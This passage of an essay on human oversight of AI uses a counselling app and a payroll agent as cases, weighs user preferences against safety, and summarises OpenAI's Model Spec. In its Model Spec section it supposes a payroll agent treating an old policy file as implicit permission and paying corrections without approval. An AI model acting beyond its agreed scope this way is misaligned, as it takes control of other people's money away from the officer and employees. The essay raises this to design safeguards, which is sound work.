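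Without this premise, the argument still holds but supports a narrower conclusion. People should be able to refuse AI, know the terms on which they use it, and choose among the terms the company can reasonably offer. It doesn't follow that the company must put a human in charge when users don't want one.

### Objections

Preferences change with experience, and young Americans have already become more comfortable with the idea of an AI therapist. Robert Levenson goes further in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, asking whether any client would still want a human therapist who worked without AI's help if AI became reliable at finding signs of suicide risk in recorded therapy sessions.

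People can change their minds about how much control they want, which is a reason to keep asking them while respecting their current answer. Surgeons still need a patient's consent, even though patients can change their minds too. When a user quickly approves fifty requests, it is harder to tell whether they have changed their mind or are just tired of being asked, so the company could ask whether they want to permit that kind of action permanently.

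People may also want oversight because they have false beliefs about it. A patient might want a clinician on call because she thinks someone reads her conversations every night as they happen, when the clinician opens only a tenth of the alerts, and not until the next morning. The company should tell her what reviewers read and how soon they respond, and ask what she prefers. Once they knew, some people would probably choose more privacy, and others would demand better review.

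If companies or lawmakers require a human for everyone because most people want one, they take AI support away from people who prefer it or can get nothing else. Only about 8% of participants in the German choice experiment preferred an AI to a human therapist, but 8% of German adults would be several million people. Wanting a human for your own care doesn't entitle you to decide for others. But the minority's choice can also hurt the majority, because a clinic whose patients mostly accept AI may stop employing therapists for those who don't. That risk justifies a duty to keep a human option open where one exists, which is much less restrictive than banning the AI.

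The most serious objection to following these preferences is that they can conflict with safety. *Framing Responsible Design of AI Mental Well-Being Support* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a conflict between self-determination and health. Self-determination supports letting informed adults choose an AI tool, and even misuse or overuse it, although it could harm them, while concern for their health may justify restricting harmful use.

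In interviews, 24 experts disagreed about whether benefits for many users can justify a severe risk to a few. Most from medicine, health policy and health technology thought the benefits could. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and potentially fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Others, mainly from ethics and design, objected to weighing only total benefits and harms. One mentioned a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot, and asked whether "for most people, it's fine" was the best standard we could manage.

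The comparison with lamotrigine leaves out the nurse, who has an estimate of the risk and discusses it with each patient before treatment. A general chatbot has no prescriber to do this, nobody has a comparable estimate of its risk, and its maker could change it next week. An adult can reasonably accept a known risk to herself, but it's less clear what she has accepted when nobody knows how large the risk is.

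What someone wants in a crisis may differ from what she would want the next morning. Earp and colleagues suggest letting competent users authorize an AI in advance to override them in certain circumstances, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The override would protect the user by following her own earlier wish. This can't help someone who first opens the app during a crisis, and users who agreed may later have good reasons to change their minds, so the app should ask again from time to time.

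### One rule, free choice or a fixed minimum

A single rule for everyone is the easiest policy to explain and enforce, and it protects people who would choose badly or never choose. But it will suit many people poorly, because even people with similar experience want different things. Workers who did the same task disagreed about automating it, and Australians who had tried both AI and a professional disagreed about which they wanted next.

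Letting each user choose allows for these differences, but choosing well is difficult. A depressed person who opens an app at midnight is unlikely to compare monitoring arrangements, and even people with a clear head can struggle. In Yan's experiment, the rules people wrote for an agent themselves blocked less overreach than the alternatives did. The company also decides which options to offer and which is the default, so it keeps much of the control it appears to give users. One user's choice can also affect others, as when a payroll officer turns off every approval request for a system that affects sixty other people.

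Giving everyone a minimum set of protections that no user can switch off, and letting each user add others, avoids most of these problems. But a cautious company could keep expanding the minimum until users had nothing left to choose. The minimum should therefore cover only harm to other people, irreversible harm, and facts that users can't check for themselves, such as whether a human reads their messages. Researchers don't seem to have tested the three policies against each other, so choosing this one is a matter of judgement.

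### Setting the minimum by task

Daniel Barron, also in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, would decide on oversight task by task. He would define the clinical task, describe the AI system that would do it, and compare the system with how humans do the same job. He would leave booking appointments and standard advice about sleep to AI. For higher-risk decisions, such as a definitive diagnosis, he expects people to want and need significant human oversight.

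This is Barron's view, and others in the volume disagree. Nicholas Jacobson would base the level of oversight on the evidence that a system is safe and effective, so the same task could need less supervision after better trials. Arthur Kleinman thinks a human must always be in the loop, partly because nobody has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias. That reason supports independent testing more than a human in every conversation, since outside experts can measure patients' results without approving each message.

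Barron's method suits the payroll office better than the counselling app. The officer can separate finding an error from paying money, because the agent does them in sequence. In therapy, a conversation about sleep can turn into a disclosure about suicide within a single message. Cooper and colleagues raise the same difficulty and leave it for future research.

### Setting the minimum by role

Cooper and colleagues look at what a tool's maker promises rather than at each task. They studied tools that people use without a clinician, and drew four comparisons from interviews and a review of more than 100 documents on American health policy.

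| The tool resembles | What it offers | What its maker owes the user |
|---|---|---|
| A nutritional supplement | General well-being, with little or no guarantee | Honest and complete information |
| A yoga instructor | Guided practice, such as journaling, with little or no guarantee | Honest and complete information |
| An over-the-counter drug | Proven relief for a specific condition | Evidence that it is safe and works, plus honest information |
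| A primary care provider | Proven relief, or referral to someone who can help | Care and an effective referral |

Whether a tool is compared to a supplement or to a primary care provider determines who has to act when it doesn't help. Someone using a supplement has to notice this and look elsewhere, whereas a primary care provider has to find the patient another treatment or refer them. For supplement-like tools, the experts worried less about effectiveness than about people using the tools in place of clinical care or friends. The clinicians among them called a proper suicide risk assessment and a guaranteed referral "non-negotiable" for well-being tools in general.

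The experts also asked about a tool's "active ingredient", the proven method by which it is supposed to help, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. None of them thought a tool was responsibly designed if its maker couldn't name its active ingredient. ChatGPT doesn't meet this standard when people use it to relax, although it may still make them feel better.

All of this is expert opinion. Cooper and colleagues chose not to interview users because they were studying benefits and risks that nobody can yet fully observe. Like the FDA's device rules, their scheme rewards companies for promising little, since a supplement is the easiest role to fill. One expert pointed out that people eat Oreos with the nutrition label in front of them, so a warning label might not change much.

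Regulators could reduce this problem by following advice from Earp and colleagues, who suggest that companies publicly declare the role they intend a system to fill, and that regulators regularly survey users to find out which role they think it has. If a company sells an app as a journal and most of its users treat it as their therapist, it seems fair to give the company a therapist's duty to refer them. Earp and colleagues also want designers to have the system repeat the limits of its role whenever a user goes beyond them, and regulators to make companies disclose how they earn money. A user who thinks a chatbot cares for her may not suspect that an advertiser has influenced its advice.

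They advise users to learn what a system can do by trying it on low-stakes problems in familiar subjects. The payroll officer could have the agent redo last year's corrections and compare its answers with hers, but a therapy patient has no such answers to use for comparison.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI already sets something like a fixed minimum and allows choice above it. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, and nobody can override a Root rule in a conversation. Within those limits, a model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer kind of answer (OpenAI, 2025, October version). When a model might be wrong, it should express uncertainty and give users the information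 they need to decide for themselves.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes control of AI being "concentrated in the hands of a few". OpenAI consults the public about the Model Spec but still writes its Root rules, so the company sets the limits on what users can choose.

The rules on emotional support limit those choices to protect users from dependence. Since October 2025, a Root-level section has discouraged language that could isolate users or make them rely emotionally on the model, even when users see the model as a companion. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says OpenAI is adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

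OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct users who express suicidal intent to professional help, including the 988 crisis line in the US and Samaritans in the UK. The Model Spec's guidance on self-harm also covers delusions and mania. In these cases, a model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* sets stricter protections for teenagers. It puts their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, and a model should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk.

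The Model Spec compares an AI agent to a consultant whose client has agreed what the work includes. The agent may act only if the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the permitted actions, smaller goals and costs. It should prefer reversible methods, and minimise and disclose any actions it can't reverse.

"Implicit" agreement could cause trouble in the payroll office. An officer who tells the agent to "fix last month's pay" may want it only to calculate the corrections, or also to pay them. OpenAI also lets a model treat tool output as having implicit authority in some cases, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An agent might therefore read in an old policy file that small corrections need no approval, and start paying them.

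The release notes include no specific rule for a model whose conversations a clinician supervises, or for an AI coworker that several people share. Their rule about agreed scope mentions only the user, so it leaves the agent's obligations to the sixty employees undefined.

Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them either. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. A clinic or employer still needs limits outside the model, such as a payment system that rejects any transfer without the officer's approval.

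### What the counselling app should do

The woman with depression should make most of her choices when she signs up. The app should first tell her that it is an AI, whether anyone reads her messages, when clinicians are on duty and how quickly they usually respond. She can then decide whether alerts go to a clinician, a friend or both, and whether they include what she wrote. The app should also tell her that it will seek help without her permission if her life is in immediate danger.

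| Situation | Who decides | What the app does | If no human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood, no sign of danger | She does | Continues, and suggests a clinician if she isn't improving | Offers other ways to get an appointment |
| Possible suicidal thoughts | She does, unless she agreed in advance to an alert | Stops the exercise, asks about her safety, shows a crisis line and offers a person | Tells her so, offers the crisis line again and keeps talking to her |
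| Immediate danger to her life | The clinician on duty | Alerts the clinician, tells her it has done so, and shares only what the clinician needs | Tries a second clinician for a few minutes, then contacts emergency services |

Possible suicidal thoughts are the hardest case to handle because most of the app's flags may be false alarms. The app can ask the user about them and show a crisis line number without permission, since neither reveals anything to anyone else. Telling a clinician takes away some of the user's privacy. If the user hasn't agreed to that in advance and says no when asked, the app should accept the answer, ask again later in the conversation, and watch for signs of immediate danger.

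One clinician whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed suggested that tools watch for extremely positive or negative behaviour in three to five interactions in a row, even if they are spread over 24 hours. This could detect a decline that isn't visible in any single message. But a depressed user might meet this condition most weeks, so it seems better to respond by asking how she is than by alerting someone.

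An app that contacts emergency services by itself makes the final decision, which few people want AI to do. Earp and colleagues accept that an AI may have to make critical decisions alone when no human can intervene in time, though their main example is a self-driving car. The app should contact emergency services only if the user has said that she is harming herself or is about to, and only after the clinicians have failed to respond. If it acted on weaker signs, it could send the police to many people who were in no danger. A company that can't staff the night shift should say so before she signs up, because it would be relying on this last resort every night.

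Surveys and interviews support having a human decide in emergencies and letting the user choose whom to alert first. Clinicians' opinions support the risk assessment and the referral. The other parts are judgement calls, including waiting a few minutes and accepting the user's refusal when the danger is unclear. No trial has shown that this arrangement saves more lives than a simpler one, and local law may require something different.

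### What the payroll agent should do

At the payroll office, the employer should set the minimum level of human control and let the officer add to it. She could ask to approve smaller payments than company policy requires, but she couldn't abolish approval altogether. Before the agent starts, it should tell her which records it will use, which pay rule it will apply and which steps it can't undo.

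| Step | Who decides | What the agent does | If no human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors and calculating pay | The agent | Works alone and records its reasoning | Continues |
| An unclear pay rule | The officer | Asks before applying the rule to anyone | Sets those cases aside and finishes the others |
| Sending the payments | The officer, or the head of payroll for large totals | Shows the total and the unusual cases, then waits for approval | Asks a named deputy, and pays nobody until someone approves |
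| The officer rejects a correction | The head of payroll | Passes on the officer's reasons and its own | Keeps the case open and reminds them |

The limit on automatic payments should apply to the whole batch of corrections. Under the $300 limit on each correction, the agent could pay nearly $18,000 across sixty corrections without anyone's approval. A $1,000 limit on the total would still let it fix one person's missing hour.

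The officer's approval is useful only if she checks the right things. She should start by checking that the agent has read the pay rule correctly, because if it hasn't, all sixty payments are probably wrong. Then, instead of recalculating every payment, she could compare a few with the timesheets and look closely at anyone with an unusual shift.

The officer may feel that the agent is reporting her when it sends rejected corrections to the head of payroll. But the money belongs to the employees, who might otherwise never learn that anyone had found the error. The employer should tell her about this before she starts working with the agent.

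When nobody answers, the payroll agent should wait, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. The counselling app has to act, since a delay there could be fatal. A late payment can still harm employees, as one of the sixty may have rent due on Friday. The employer should therefore always name a deputy, and the payroll office should tell employees if their money will be late.

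Payroll clerks' ratings support letting the agent do the calculations. In one experiment, people preferred an agent that checked with them during a task, which supports having the agent ask early about the pay rule. The students' reaction to the email supports requiring approval before a payment that is hard to reverse. The samples were small, and none of the studies involved real payroll payments. The $1,000 limit, the deputy and the route to the head of payroll are judgement calls, and each employer would have to adapt them.

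The sixty employees should get a note with their payment explaining that an AI found the error, how it calculated the amount, and who can correct it.
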